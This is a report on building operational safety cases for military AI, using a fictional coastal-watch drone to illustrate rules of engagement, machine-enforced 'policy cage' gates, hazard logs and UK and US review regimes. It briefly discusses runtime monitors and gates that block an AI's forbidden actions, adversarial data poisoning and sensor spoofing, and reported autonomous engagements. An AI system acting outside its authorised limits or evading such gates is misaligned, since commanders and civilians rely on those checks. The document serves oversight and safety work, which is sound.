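# Operational safety cases for military AI: hazards, fallback states and machine-enforced rules of engagement

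## Mission threads, rules of engagement and safety cases

An operational safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, in a given setting, with given operators. Nuclear plant and railway operators have long written such cases, as have armed forces for their ships, aircraft and munitions. The newer problem is writing one for a military mission in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does part of the work, such as labelling ships in a radar picture or proposing targets to an officer.

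Safety cases for military AI are difficult to make partly because of the software. When earlier automated weapons killed the wrong people, investigators could trace the accident through logic that a programmer had written. Modern AI systems learn from examples instead, and according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nobody can reliably predict their behaviour in conditions unlike those of their training. Safety cases are also difficult because some military equipment is meant to do harm, and law and orders govern when it may do so.

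### The mission thread

The US Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* defines a mission thread as the sequence of events, activities, decisions and interactions that leads to a mission's objective. The thread does not specify who or what performs each task. A companion description, the "mission engineering thread", assigns the tasks to particular people, systems and organisations. A safety case needs both, because the risks of identifying a ship depend on whether an experienced analyst or a classifier does it. Here, "mission thread" therefore means the ordered steps, people, systems and data exchanges that carry out a military task from start to finish. This is close to the usage of NATO (2023), whose operational mission threads combine external events, operator activities and automated activities in one end-to-end sequence.

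For missions that may end in an attack, the usual frame has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts, the phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, and "engage" and "assess" joined it later. People in the trade call it the kill chain, although the same steps serve for jamming a radio or dropping supplies. In plainer words, and with the places where AI may come in:

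1. Finding. A sensor picks up something that may matter, such as a radar return or an intercepted call. Software may sift the feeds and flag what is unusual.
2. Identifying ("fix"). An analyst or a classifier works out what the object is and where exactly it is. Italy, in a reservation printed in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, places the positive identification of targets that turn up during an operation in this step.
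3. Tracking. The force keeps the object in view and keeps its identity attached to it. Software may join up separate sightings and predict where a vessel will go next.
4. Deciding ("target"). A commander chooses whether to act, against what and by which means, and checks the choice against law and orders. Software may rank candidates, propose options or estimate the harm to civilians.
5. Acting ("engage"). The force warns, jams, boards or fires. Software may steer the aircraft or guide the missile.
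6. Assessing. Somebody establishes what the action did, perhaps with software that compares images from before and after.

An early error affects every later step that relies on it. If the classifier labels a trawler as a patrol boat in the second step, the ranking in the fourth step and the estimate of civilian harm will both be based on the wrong type of vessel. This is the main reason for the safety case to cover the whole thread rather than the classifier alone.

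A safety case for an AI system has to remain valid when a mission's equipment or conditions change, or else state that it no longer holds. The US Department of Defense's *Mission Architecture Style Guide* (2025) illustrates both kinds of change with a simplified helicopter raid on Iraqi air defences in 1991. It calls adding a radio-relay aircraft to the baseline plan an "alternative" and flying the same raid in a sandstorm an "excursion". The sandstorm changes how the crews navigate, with one group of helicopters dropping light sticks to mark calibration points for the other.

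### What the AI may be doing

Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) lists several AI systems involved in targeting. The American LRASM anti-ship missile can reportedly select and engage targets by itself, and a Turkish Kargu-2 drone allegedly followed and engaged people in Libya in 2020 without an operator's direct control. Israel's Lavender and Gospel support targeting decisions but do not carry them out.

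Software of that second sort is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes how one might work. AI agents combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only the aircraft already overhead, and the system returns one with a bigger blast radius and a revised estimate. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

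Nothing in that sequence fires without a human decision, but the commander receives the list, the options and the estimate ready-made. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not decision support. A safety case that also left out decision support would miss much of the risk.

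### Law, rules of engagement, directives and intent

An officer about to use force answers to several layers of authority at once. The outermost is the law of armed conflict, the international law that binds all parties to a war. Three of its principles recur constantly:

- Distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.
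- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions are the duty to take constant care, in planning and in execution, to spare civilians and civilian objects.

"Proportionality" has a second meaning in self-defence, where it limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. A programmer could easily confuse the two meanings and encode the wrong rule.

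Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, against whom and how force may be used. Under the US joint definition, reproduced in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), they are directives that set the circumstances and limits for starting or continuing combat. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) notes that ROE have the status of guidance in some countries and of lawful commands in others. Real ROE are generally secret, so this unclassified handbook, written by naval and military lawyers from four countries, is unusually useful to outsiders.

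ROE can permit less than the law does, but never more. For example, a government may forbid any attack in which its forces foresee civilian harm, although the law would allow some. Missions are assigned by operation orders, not ROE. Two conventions in the handbook matter when writing ROE for a machine. Under its "restrictive" approach, if the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. A higher commander can also "retain" a rule, so that nobody may use it until that commander approves.

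Targeting directives are more specific. They list restricted targets and places that forces must not strike. An entry on a no-strike list may rest on law, as with a hospital, or on policy alone. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 doctrine, one nation stresses that striking a listed object does not always violate the law. Such a strike would still breach orders. Tactical directives, which Vestner treats separately, regulate particular kinds of mission or weapon within an operation.

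Commander's intent is looser than any of these. It is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, and subordinates use it when the plan no longer fits events. It can tighten the limits on force but cannot create an authority that the law or the ROE withhold.

Cole and colleagues supply a model checklist for planned attacks that combines these layers. An officer can look up the answers to the first two questions, which are whether there is authority under the ROE and whether the objective is on a no-strike or restricted list. The later questions are harder and include whether the target contributes effectively to enemy military action, whether another target would give the same advantage at less risk, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

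Allies sometimes interpret these layers differently. The United States has entered a reservation against the definition of distinction in a later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, and another because its own definition of "target" is narrower than the alliance's. Some nations consider defending one's unit a right, while others consider it an obligation as well. Cole and colleagues advise coalition partners to negotiate these differences instead of settling for the lowest common denominator, and to tell one another about any that remain.

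### Safety and its neighbours

Safety in a weapon system concerns unintended harm. A missile that hits a ferry instead of the warship its crew aimed at is a safety failure, but one that sinks the warship is not, even though it kills people. Whether the weapon achieves its intended military effect is a question of effectiveness. This needs its own evidence, because a drone that never leaves the hangar would be safe but ineffective.

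Security concerns deliberate interference, for example when an adversary poisons the training data or feeds the sensors false signals. Rosen and Anderson-Samways separate it from other sources of failure, such as a system that pursues a subtly wrong objective or operators who trust the system too much. The distinction helps engineers choose remedies, since encryption will not fix a badly chosen training objective. It makes no difference to the people harmed, however. A safety case that assumed no interference would be worth little in a war, so it has to treat attack as one of the causes of unintended harm.

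Legal violations and safety failures can occur independently. Cole and colleagues tie the right of self-defence to a reasonable belief, on the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. A crew that fires on a speedboat in that belief may therefore have acted lawfully even if the boat turns out to carry tourists, which is a grave safety failure. Conversely, a system may work exactly as designed when it carries out its operator's unlawful order to strike a hospital ship.

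Collateral damage is hard to classify because the commander foresees the harm but does not aim at it. One workable rule is to treat harm as part of the decision if it falls within the estimate that an authorised commander accepted, and as a safety failure if it exceeds that estimate. The safety case should then cover errors such as software estimating zero collateral damage because it overlooked a ferry. It should also cover deliberate unlawful use, at least where a technical limit could have stopped it. This notion of safety is wider than brakes or boilers require, but a narrower one would leave out the harms that people most fear from military AI.

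### The policy cage

ROE define what force a unit may use, and a natural step is to put them into a form that a computer can check. A policy cage is a set of machine-readable limits on a system's actions, together with the gate that enforces them. The gate is a separate component from the AI model. It compares each proposed action with the rules and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a named person, who must decide before the action can proceed. "Policy cage" is a descriptive label, not an established doctrinal term.

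The concepts closest to machine-enforced rules of engagement (ROE) in the literature are the ethical governor, the runtime monitor and the policy card. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the "ethical governor" in the 2000s as a component between an autonomous weapon's decision software and the weapon itself that suppresses actions in breach of encoded law or ROE. A runtime monitor is a general software engineering tool, a program that watches another program as it runs and reports or stops any departure from a written specification. The policy card is the most recent of the three. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) defines it as a versioned, machine-readable file of rules for one deployed system, each with the effect "allow", "deny" or "require escalation".

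A card mostly corresponds to the rules part of a policy cage. Mavračić intends it for both enforcement software and the AI agent, which is supposed to read the card and behave accordingly. A policy cage should not depend on the model understanding the rules, because the gate blocks forbidden actions either way.

### A fictional mission: the coastal watch

One invented mission will serve as the running example. Every name and number in it is illustrative.

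Two allied states, Arden and Borrin, are at war with a neighbour whose small boats lay mines off their shared coast. One morning, a coalition drone watches a rectangle of sea that runs 60 km along the coast and 40 km out from it. The drone watches from 04:00 to 10:00, and the sun rises at 06:10. It carries radar, daylight and infrared cameras, a receiver for the identity signals that larger ships broadcast, and two small guided missiles. About 120 vessels cross the area during those six hours, most of them fishing boats.

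On board, an AI classifier labels each vessel and an autopilot flies the route. A satellite link carries pictures to an operations centre ashore and commands back to the drone, with a delay of about two seconds. The link drops out a few times in a morning, usually for less than a minute. In the centre, a decision-support system ranks the vessels by apparent threat. An officer decides on any use of force. The gate runs on the drone, between the mission software and the controls, so it keeps working when the link drops out.

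Arden's officer has the watch until 07:00, when Borrin's officer takes over. Each officer follows their own country's rules of engagement, and both sets of rules prohibit any action they do not explicitly authorise.

| | Arden, 04:00–07:00 | Borrin, 07:00–10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Enemy naval vessels; any vessel seen laying mines | Only a vessel committing a hostile act, which includes laying mines |
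| Identification | Camera image and one other sensor | Camera image that the officer has personally viewed |
| Expected civilian harm | Allowed if not excessive, but the coalition commander must approve | No attack if any is foreseeable |
| Distance from shore | No weapons within 5 km | No weapons within 10 km |
| Warning | When time allows | Always, except in self-defence |

Mavračić's *Boundary Crossing* uses a similar scenario to promote policy cards. Three coalition drones patrol a contested coast under three national sets of ROE, and one finds a possible target near a jurisdiction boundary 47 seconds after the rules change. The card blocks the autonomous strike and alerts the mission commander. The scenario is imaginary, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works.

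At 06:40 in the coastal watch, the radar shows a small vessel 8 km offshore that stops every few hundred metres. The classifier labels it a fast attack craft with a score of 0.81, and the decision-support system moves it to the top of the list. The vessel might be laying mines or setting fishing pots. If the cameras showed mines going over the side and nobody else were near, Arden's officer would have authority to attack at 06:55. At 07:05, with the vessel in the same place and the law unchanged, Borrin's officer would not, because 8 km is inside Borrin's coastal limit.

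## What an operational safety case contains

At 06:40 on the coastal watch, an officer can consult the rules of engagement to see whether attacking the small vessel would be permissible. Somebody must already have decided that this drone, with this classifier and these officers, was fit to fly the watch. The operational safety case sets out the grounds for that decision in a form that other people can check.

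### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the gate blocks every missile launch within 5 km of the shore". Evidence is the material that bears on the claim, including test results, code analysis and maintenance records. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the official guidance for British military aircraft, follows the work of Tim Kelly of the University of York on this point. Kelly observed that engineers often neglect the argument, piling up evidence and leaving readers to work out what it proves.

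Suppose testers show the coastal watch's classifier 2,000 pictures of small boats and it labels 94% of them correctly. To use this result to support the claim that the classifier is good enough for the mission, someone has to argue that the pictures resemble what the drone will see, including the local types of fishing boat, from the same height, in infrared before sunrise. If the testers took every picture at midday, the 94% is little evidence of how well the classifier will work in the first two hours of the watch.

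A safety case has to break large claims into smaller ones. In the manual's worked example, the claim that aircrew are competent rests on three subclaims: they are qualified, they have practised recently enough, and examiners assess them periodically. Flying logbooks support the second subclaim, but a logbook proves little if nobody checks it, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors review the logbooks every month. Much of the evidence in an operational case similarly concerns what people keep doing, as well as documents they once produced.

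The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for project teams also known as SMP12, ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, come first, followed by inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, and then appeals to expert opinion or custom. Arguments about AI models mostly have to be inductive, since nobody can test a classifier on every boat in every sea. A deductive argument may be possible for the gate. Its rule about distance from the shore is a few lines of code, and an engineer might prove that no launch command gets through when the drone's reported position is inside the limit. The proof would not rule out a launch inside the limit if the reported position were wrong.

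The safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence. People usually read a safety case report, which summarises the case at a particular date. Officials sign the report because the full case can include several thousand pages of test data, too many for anyone to sensibly approve.

### The contents, for the coastal watch

The Military Aviation Authority suggests five questions for any safety case: What are we looking at? What could go wrong? How bad could it be? What has been done about it, or could be? What if it happens anyway? For a mission that uses AI, the answers fill about eleven entries.

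| Part of the case | Illustrative entry for the coastal watch |
|---|---|
| System and mission description | The drone, its sensors and missiles, the classifier (version 3.2), the gate, the satellite link and the decision-support system, with a list of who or what performs each step of the mission thread |
| Operating envelope | The 60 by 40 km area from 04:00 to 10:00, with waves below 2 m, visibility above 5 km and no gap in the link longer than 60 seconds |
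| Hazard log | A running record of hazards, such as "the system presents a fishing boat as an attack craft", with the causes, controls and owner of each |
| Controls | The gate, the national identification rules and the officer's own decision |
| Fallback states | Surveillance with weapons locked; return to base |
| Human roles and training | Two watch officers, each trained on their own country's rules and on simulated watches with misleading labels |
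| Evidence | Trials off the same coast, analysis of the gate's code, simulator results and logs from earlier watches |
| Assumptions | The drone knows its position to within 50 m, even when the enemy jams satellite navigation |
| Residual risk | The chance that the sensors and the officer all mistake a civilian boat for a minelayer |
| Accepting authority | One named senior officer from Arden and one from Borrin |
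| Conditions for withdrawal | A gate failure that nobody can explain, a new classifier version without new tests, or a change in the boats that the enemy uses |

A safety case needs a defined operating envelope. The Military Aviation Authority says a claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe for all operations in all environments is likely to be unconvincing, so the owner of the case must first define the aircraft, the operation, the environment and "acceptably safe". The aircraft needs defining because two of the same type may carry different modifications and weapons. If it carries AI, the definition must also name the software version, because two drones that look identical but run different versions can label the same boat differently.

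When a commander wants to start using a system before all the evidence is in, the usual compromise is a caveat, a temporary limit on how people may use the system. SMP12 lists four questions about any caveat: how the people concerned will learn of it, how it will be enforced, whether it creates new hazards, and whether it might interact badly with other caveats. The third question is easy to overlook. Suppose the safety case for the coastal watch forbids relying on the classifier before sunrise at 06:10. If the 120 vessels arrive evenly through the morning, the officer must now identify about 43 of them in the dark without the classifier's help. The caveat removes one source of error but creates a new hazard by overworking the officer.

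Assumptions need their own list. SMP12 recommends that specialists review it well before the report is due, because a reviewer who first sees an assumption in the finished report is under pressure to accept it. In the example, a navigation specialist would probably object to the 50 m figure. It may fail under jamming, so it is a claim that needs evidence.

British practice uses two terms for residual risk. A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" when the cost, time and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it to gain some benefit, and is confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) says that tolerable does not mean acceptable. For high-risk activities, the ministry can appoint "duty holders", named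 people who are personally accountable for the risk and should have the authority and resources to manage it. A contractor may write most of the safety case, but the duty holder is responsible for accepting the risk.

The conclusion of a safety case may also be that the system is not safe enough. SMP12 treats this as a valid result and leaves the decision on use to the duty holder. Under the same guidance, teams should keep trying to refute the case throughout the system's life, and take the system out of service if the counter-evidence is serious enough. It makes sense to write the conditions for withdrawal in advance, because few officers will want to ground their only drone over an odd log entry when there are mines in the water.

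### From a design-time case to an operational one

Kelly describes three stages of a safety case. The preliminary case, written after the project has defined its requirements, describes how the team intends to meet the safety requirements. The interim case follows the initial design and gives evidence that the specification captures those requirements. The operational case, completed immediately before the system enters use in its intended role, must contain the full argument and evidence that the system meets the safety requirements.

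The operational case concerns whether the system is safe with the crews, orders, maintenance and weather it actually gets, while the first two stages concern whether it can be safe. British military aviation keeps separate cases for test flying and for service, even when the aircraft is the same. The test-flying case can rely on specialist crews and a tightly controlled setting, but the service case may have to cover any qualified crew, anywhere in the world, in poor weather. A developer's case for the classifier has the same limits as a test-flying case. It may show that the software performed well with engineers watching it, which is weak evidence of how it will perform with a tired officer on the early watch.

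An operational case must also be revised as circumstances change. SMP12's reasons for revision include new activities, a changed operating environment, accidents, inspection findings and major changes in technology. Retraining a classifier also counts, although the list doesn't name it, because all the earlier test results are then evidence about a different system, even though the drone looks the same. The enemy can also invalidate the evidence without any change by the coalition. If the minelayers switch to captured fishing boats, for example, the classifier's test results no longer apply to the boats it will encounter.

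The case also changes owner. In the British air model, the official responsible for buying the aircraft owns the early versions and hands the case over to the operator's duty holder before service begins. If two organisations fly the same type for different purposes, each needs its own case, though they may share much of the evidence. On that principle, Arden and Borrin would each write a case for the same drone. Both cases could include the classifier tests, but each would need its own argument that the officer follows the right rules, because the rules differ.

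### The British model

British law moved towards this approach with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which replaced lists of prescribed precautions with general goals. The inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which fire destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people, led to compulsory safety cases offshore. In airline flying, by contrast, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make their own argument. The Military Aviation Authority accepts this as adequate because civil flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. Military flying does not, so the authority wants a single case, owned by the operator, that covers the aircraft, the people and the environment together.

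The authority's model has a double claim at its centre, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its operators are operating it safely. Around this claim sit five "facets", each of which needs an argument of its own:

- Context covers the equipment, its tasks and the environment. For the coastal watch this includes the small wooden boats that fish there.
- "Hazards managed" concerns whether the team has found the hazards and dealt with them, including those that cross departmental lines. A weakness in the design may depend on operator training for its remedy, and the authority says that organisations often miss such links.
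- Regulatory compliance includes an explicit account of every waiver and exemption.
- Confidence in the case depends on who gathered the evidence, whether they were competent, and whether independent reviewers have examined it.
- An effective safety management system is the organisation's routine for reporting, supervising and learning. Without one, the evidence goes out of date.

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds AI-specific requirements to these general safety rules. It applies from planning to use and covers ethical as well as technical risks. Designated Responsible AI Senior Officers are responsible for seeing that their organisations comply. A project that follows JSP 936 still needs a safety case.

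The British air model has a gap that matters for targeting. It grew out of concern for aircrew and people under the flight path, and the research behind the manual put some aspects of military capability, such as the lethality of weapons, outside the scope of air safety. A mid-air collision between the coastal drone and a rescue helicopter is plainly an air-safety hazard, but a missile that works perfectly and sinks a fishing boat because the classifier mislabelled the boat fits less easily. The safety case can cover such a hazard, but the people writing it have to decide to include it.

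### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

The Royal Navy also distinguishes a ship that is safe to operate from a crew that operates it safely. The first half concerns the equipment, which needs a sound design, proper maintenance and known limits. The second concerns people and places, and in the Military Aviation Authority's worked example it covers orders, supervision, crew competence and the suitability of airfields and airspace. The division is convenient because different organisations can supply the evidence for each half, with engineers answering for the equipment and commanders for how their people use it.

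Autonomy moves work from the second half of the safety case to the first. On a crewed patrol boat, a lookout identifies other vessels, and the evidence for the lookout's competence is a training record. On the coastal watch, a classifier identifies them. The classifier is part of the equipment, so the engineers are now responsible for a judgement the crew used to make. If the engineers treat the classifier as an ordinary component and the commander treats it as somebody else's equipment, neither half of the case will give a reason to believe the label "fast attack craft".

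One way to close the gap is to ask the three aircrew questions about the classifier. Is it qualified, meaning that it passed tests in conditions like the mission's? Is it current, meaning that today's boats and weather still resemble the test conditions? Does somebody reassess it at fixed intervals and after every update? The comparison has limits, because a classifier may give a confident label to an unfamiliar kind of boat, when a lookout would usually admit to not recognising it. Ten drones with the same software will also tend to make the same mistake, while lookouts' mistakes vary from person to person.

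The officer still decides whether to use force and must know when to distrust the software's label. "Operate safely" therefore needs an extra subclaim that officers can recognise when the software is outside its competence, and a certificate in ship recognition is not evidence for that subclaim.

### The American route

The United States does much of the same work but does not collect it in a single safety case. System safety engineers analyse hazards under a military standard, MIL-STD-882E. Weapon safety boards in the armed services review munitions, and lawyers review whether a new weapon is lawful. Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomy in weapons. A memo on counter-drone equipment that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how many separate approvals one system may need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists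 permission to connect to military networks, access to radio spectrum, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews.

The current edition of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. Its main requirements are these:

- Design. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase whose meaning is in dispute. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
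- Testing. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Retesting. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must confirm that its safety features still work.
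- Lost communications. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not choose new targets for itself when the link fails.
- Senior review. Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

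The coastal drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, because an officer selects each target. So it would not need the senior review, but it would still have to meet the design and testing requirements, and it could not fire either of its two missiles during a link failure unless the officer had already chosen the target. The decision-support system that ranks the vessels would fall outside the directive, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways pointed out. Which requirements apply therefore depends heavily on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

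The directive is due for revision because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days in early June 2026 to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine site's version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no revised text. One may still exist, since the Pentagon has recently changed related policy without announcing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change went unreported until Bloomberg reviewed the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

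Separate reviews let a weapons board or a military lawyer examine one matter with specialist knowledge and no stake in defending the programme as a whole. But nobody has to argue that the results, taken together, show the mission is safe. The safety board may assume a trained operator, the test team may use engineers, and the lawyer may assume that the weapon will identify targets as well as it did in the tests, so each review can be sound on its own terms while the mission remains unsafe.

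Hegseth's memo increases the reliance on earlier reviews. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and approvers must use existing clearances to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable because a unit without counter-drone equipment is in danger too. But commanders who face the same threat may operate in different settings, and a jammer that is harmless in a desert may interfere with air traffic near a city. SMP12 also lets teams reuse existing evidence, but they must argue why it applies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a new version of the memo in November, so its details may have changed.

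There are also signs of weakness after deployment. The US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for a report of 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Without monitoring, nobody would find out that a safety case had stopped being true. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

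### Nimrod and the paper safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case happened under the British system. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. There was at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed. The design itself was dangerous, and a safety case finished by 2005 should have identified the danger.

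The Military Aviation Authority's manual goes through the errors, and they are startlingly concrete:

- The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the affected compartment. There was none.
- It described the hot-air duct as in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- It treated the duct's insulation as a protection, although the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
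- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had recorded about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.
- The contractor's baseline reports left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became an exercise in writing down what everyone involved thought they already knew. More widely, he found that safety cases were too long, that consultants who had never seen the aircraft wrote them, and that auditors checked the process but not the quality of the argument. Most seriously, the writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the Nimrod safety case existed.

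Kelly had already published a similar list of traps in 2008. In what he called the "apologetic" safety case, the design is finished before anyone writes the argument, so the writers excuse whatever problems they find. He also distrusted impressive diagrams and claims such as "all hazards have been acceptably mitigated" that are backed only by a reference to a hazard log. Kelly wanted to repair safety cases rather than abolish them, so he recommended starting early enough to change the design, keeping the case in use during operations, and training reviewers to examine arguments critically.

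Haddon-Cave endorsed Kelly's analysis, and the official guidance has absorbed much of it. The Military Aviation Authority now requires contributions from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and under SMP12, teams must try to refute their own case. These requirements answer the criticism on paper, but the original problem also lay in the paperwork. It is hard to establish whether they prevent accidents, because fatal accidents are rare and nobody can compare the same fleet with and without them. A mechanic with a torch or a pilot with ten minutes to spare could have caught several of the Nimrod errors, while a more elaborate argument from the same consultants probably would not have.

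AI makes some of this harder. A mechanic can see that a fire extinguisher is missing, but nobody can tell by inspecting a classifier that it was never trained on boats with their nets out. A clean record can also make software seem safer than it has been shown to be. If the software has flown 200 watches without incident, but no officer asked to fire during them, that record is almost no evidence of whether the system would have led an officer to attack the wrong boat.

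### Draft claims for the coastal watch

Arden and Borrin decide to share one case, with a separate annex for each country's rules and a signature from each country's accepting officer. Their top claim might read:

*Within the stated operating envelope, the drone, its software and its trained officers can carry out the coastal watch with a risk of unintended death, injury, damage or unlawful harm that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.*

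Four subclaims support it. To guard against the Nimrod failing, each has a finding beside it that would defeat it.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The equipment, including the classifier and the gate, performs as specified throughout the envelope. | Sea trials before and after sunrise; analysis and testing of the gate's code | The classifier labels boats correctly by day but often fails in infrared |
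| 2. Each officer is competent and acts under the right national rules, and the gate enforces the same rules. | Training records; simulated watches; rehearsals of the 07:00 handover | In rehearsal, the gate still holds Arden's rules after Borrin's officer takes over |
| 3. The team has identified the credible hazards, and controls or fallback states keep the risk from each one tolerable. | The hazard log; reviews by officers and local mariners; fault tests | A fisherman describes a common way of setting pots that looks like minelaying and is missing from the log |
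| 4. The case still describes the system in use, and somebody will suspend the watch if it stops doing so. | Software version checks; monitoring of labels against later identifications; a practice suspension | An engineer installed a new classifier version last week and nobody repeated the tests |

The first subclaim is roughly "safe to operate" and the second "operate safely", but the gate appears in both because it must work as equipment and also hold the orders that bind the officer on watch. If it still held Arden's rules at 07:05, its distance check would allow a launch at the vessel 8 km offshore, inside the 10 km limit that Borrin's officer must obey, even if every component were working correctly.

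## How hazards are identified and specified

The hazard log is the main evidence that the team behind the coastal watch has found the credible hazards. It is useful only if its entries describe hazards, but teams can easily record, for example, a faulty part or the accident itself instead.

### Cause, hazard, mishap and consequence

Suppose the vessel on the radar at 06:40 is a fishing boat with three people on board. Their deaths could come about like this:

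- Cause: the classifier's training pictures included few boats hauling pots.
- Hazard: the officer's screen shows a fishing boat as a fast attack craft while the drone's missiles are ready to fire.
- Mishap: a missile hits the boat.
- Consequence: three people die.

The American military uses "mishap" to mean an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. The hazard can last for hours without causing a mishap, because the officer may look at the picture and recognise the fishing gear. The hazard can have causes other than classifier error, such as salt on the camera lens or software that attaches a correct label to the wrong boat. If the team recorded only "classifier error", it might retrain the classifier and leave the other causes in place.

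Separating the four also makes it clear what each control does. Better training images would make the hazard rarer, while a smaller warhead would leave it just as common but might allow some of the crew to survive the mishap.

Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the local rules of a US Air Force test site, requires hazard descriptions to avoid vague words such as "unsafe" and, if possible, references to individual components. "Classifier unsafe in low light" would fail because it uses "unsafe", and it also names a component. The document also forbids leaving out a hazard because it is hard to quantify. The whole analysis should make sense to a reviewer who knows little or nothing about the system.

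### MIL-STD-882 and the risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), is still in force with one amendment, Change 1, from September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text as current, and Arnold's rules of May 2026 still cite it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would draft a version F if the group recommended a revision. Version F does not appear to be out yet.

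Change 1 to the standard came out of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust its explosive yield. The amendment defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). This is broader than a mishap because it includes collateral damage that a commander accepted. But none of the changes Hales lists alters how the standard rates risk.

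The rating combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. There are four categories of severity:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
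- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

The matrix then gives a risk level for each combination:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
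| C. Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies when the hazard no longer exists. No amount of training or warning can earn that level.

The top severity category begins at a single death, so a missile strike on a boat carrying three people gets the same severity score as one on a ferry carrying 300. Most hazards of an armed drone can kill somebody, so their ratings depend almost entirely on probability, which is harder to estimate than severity.

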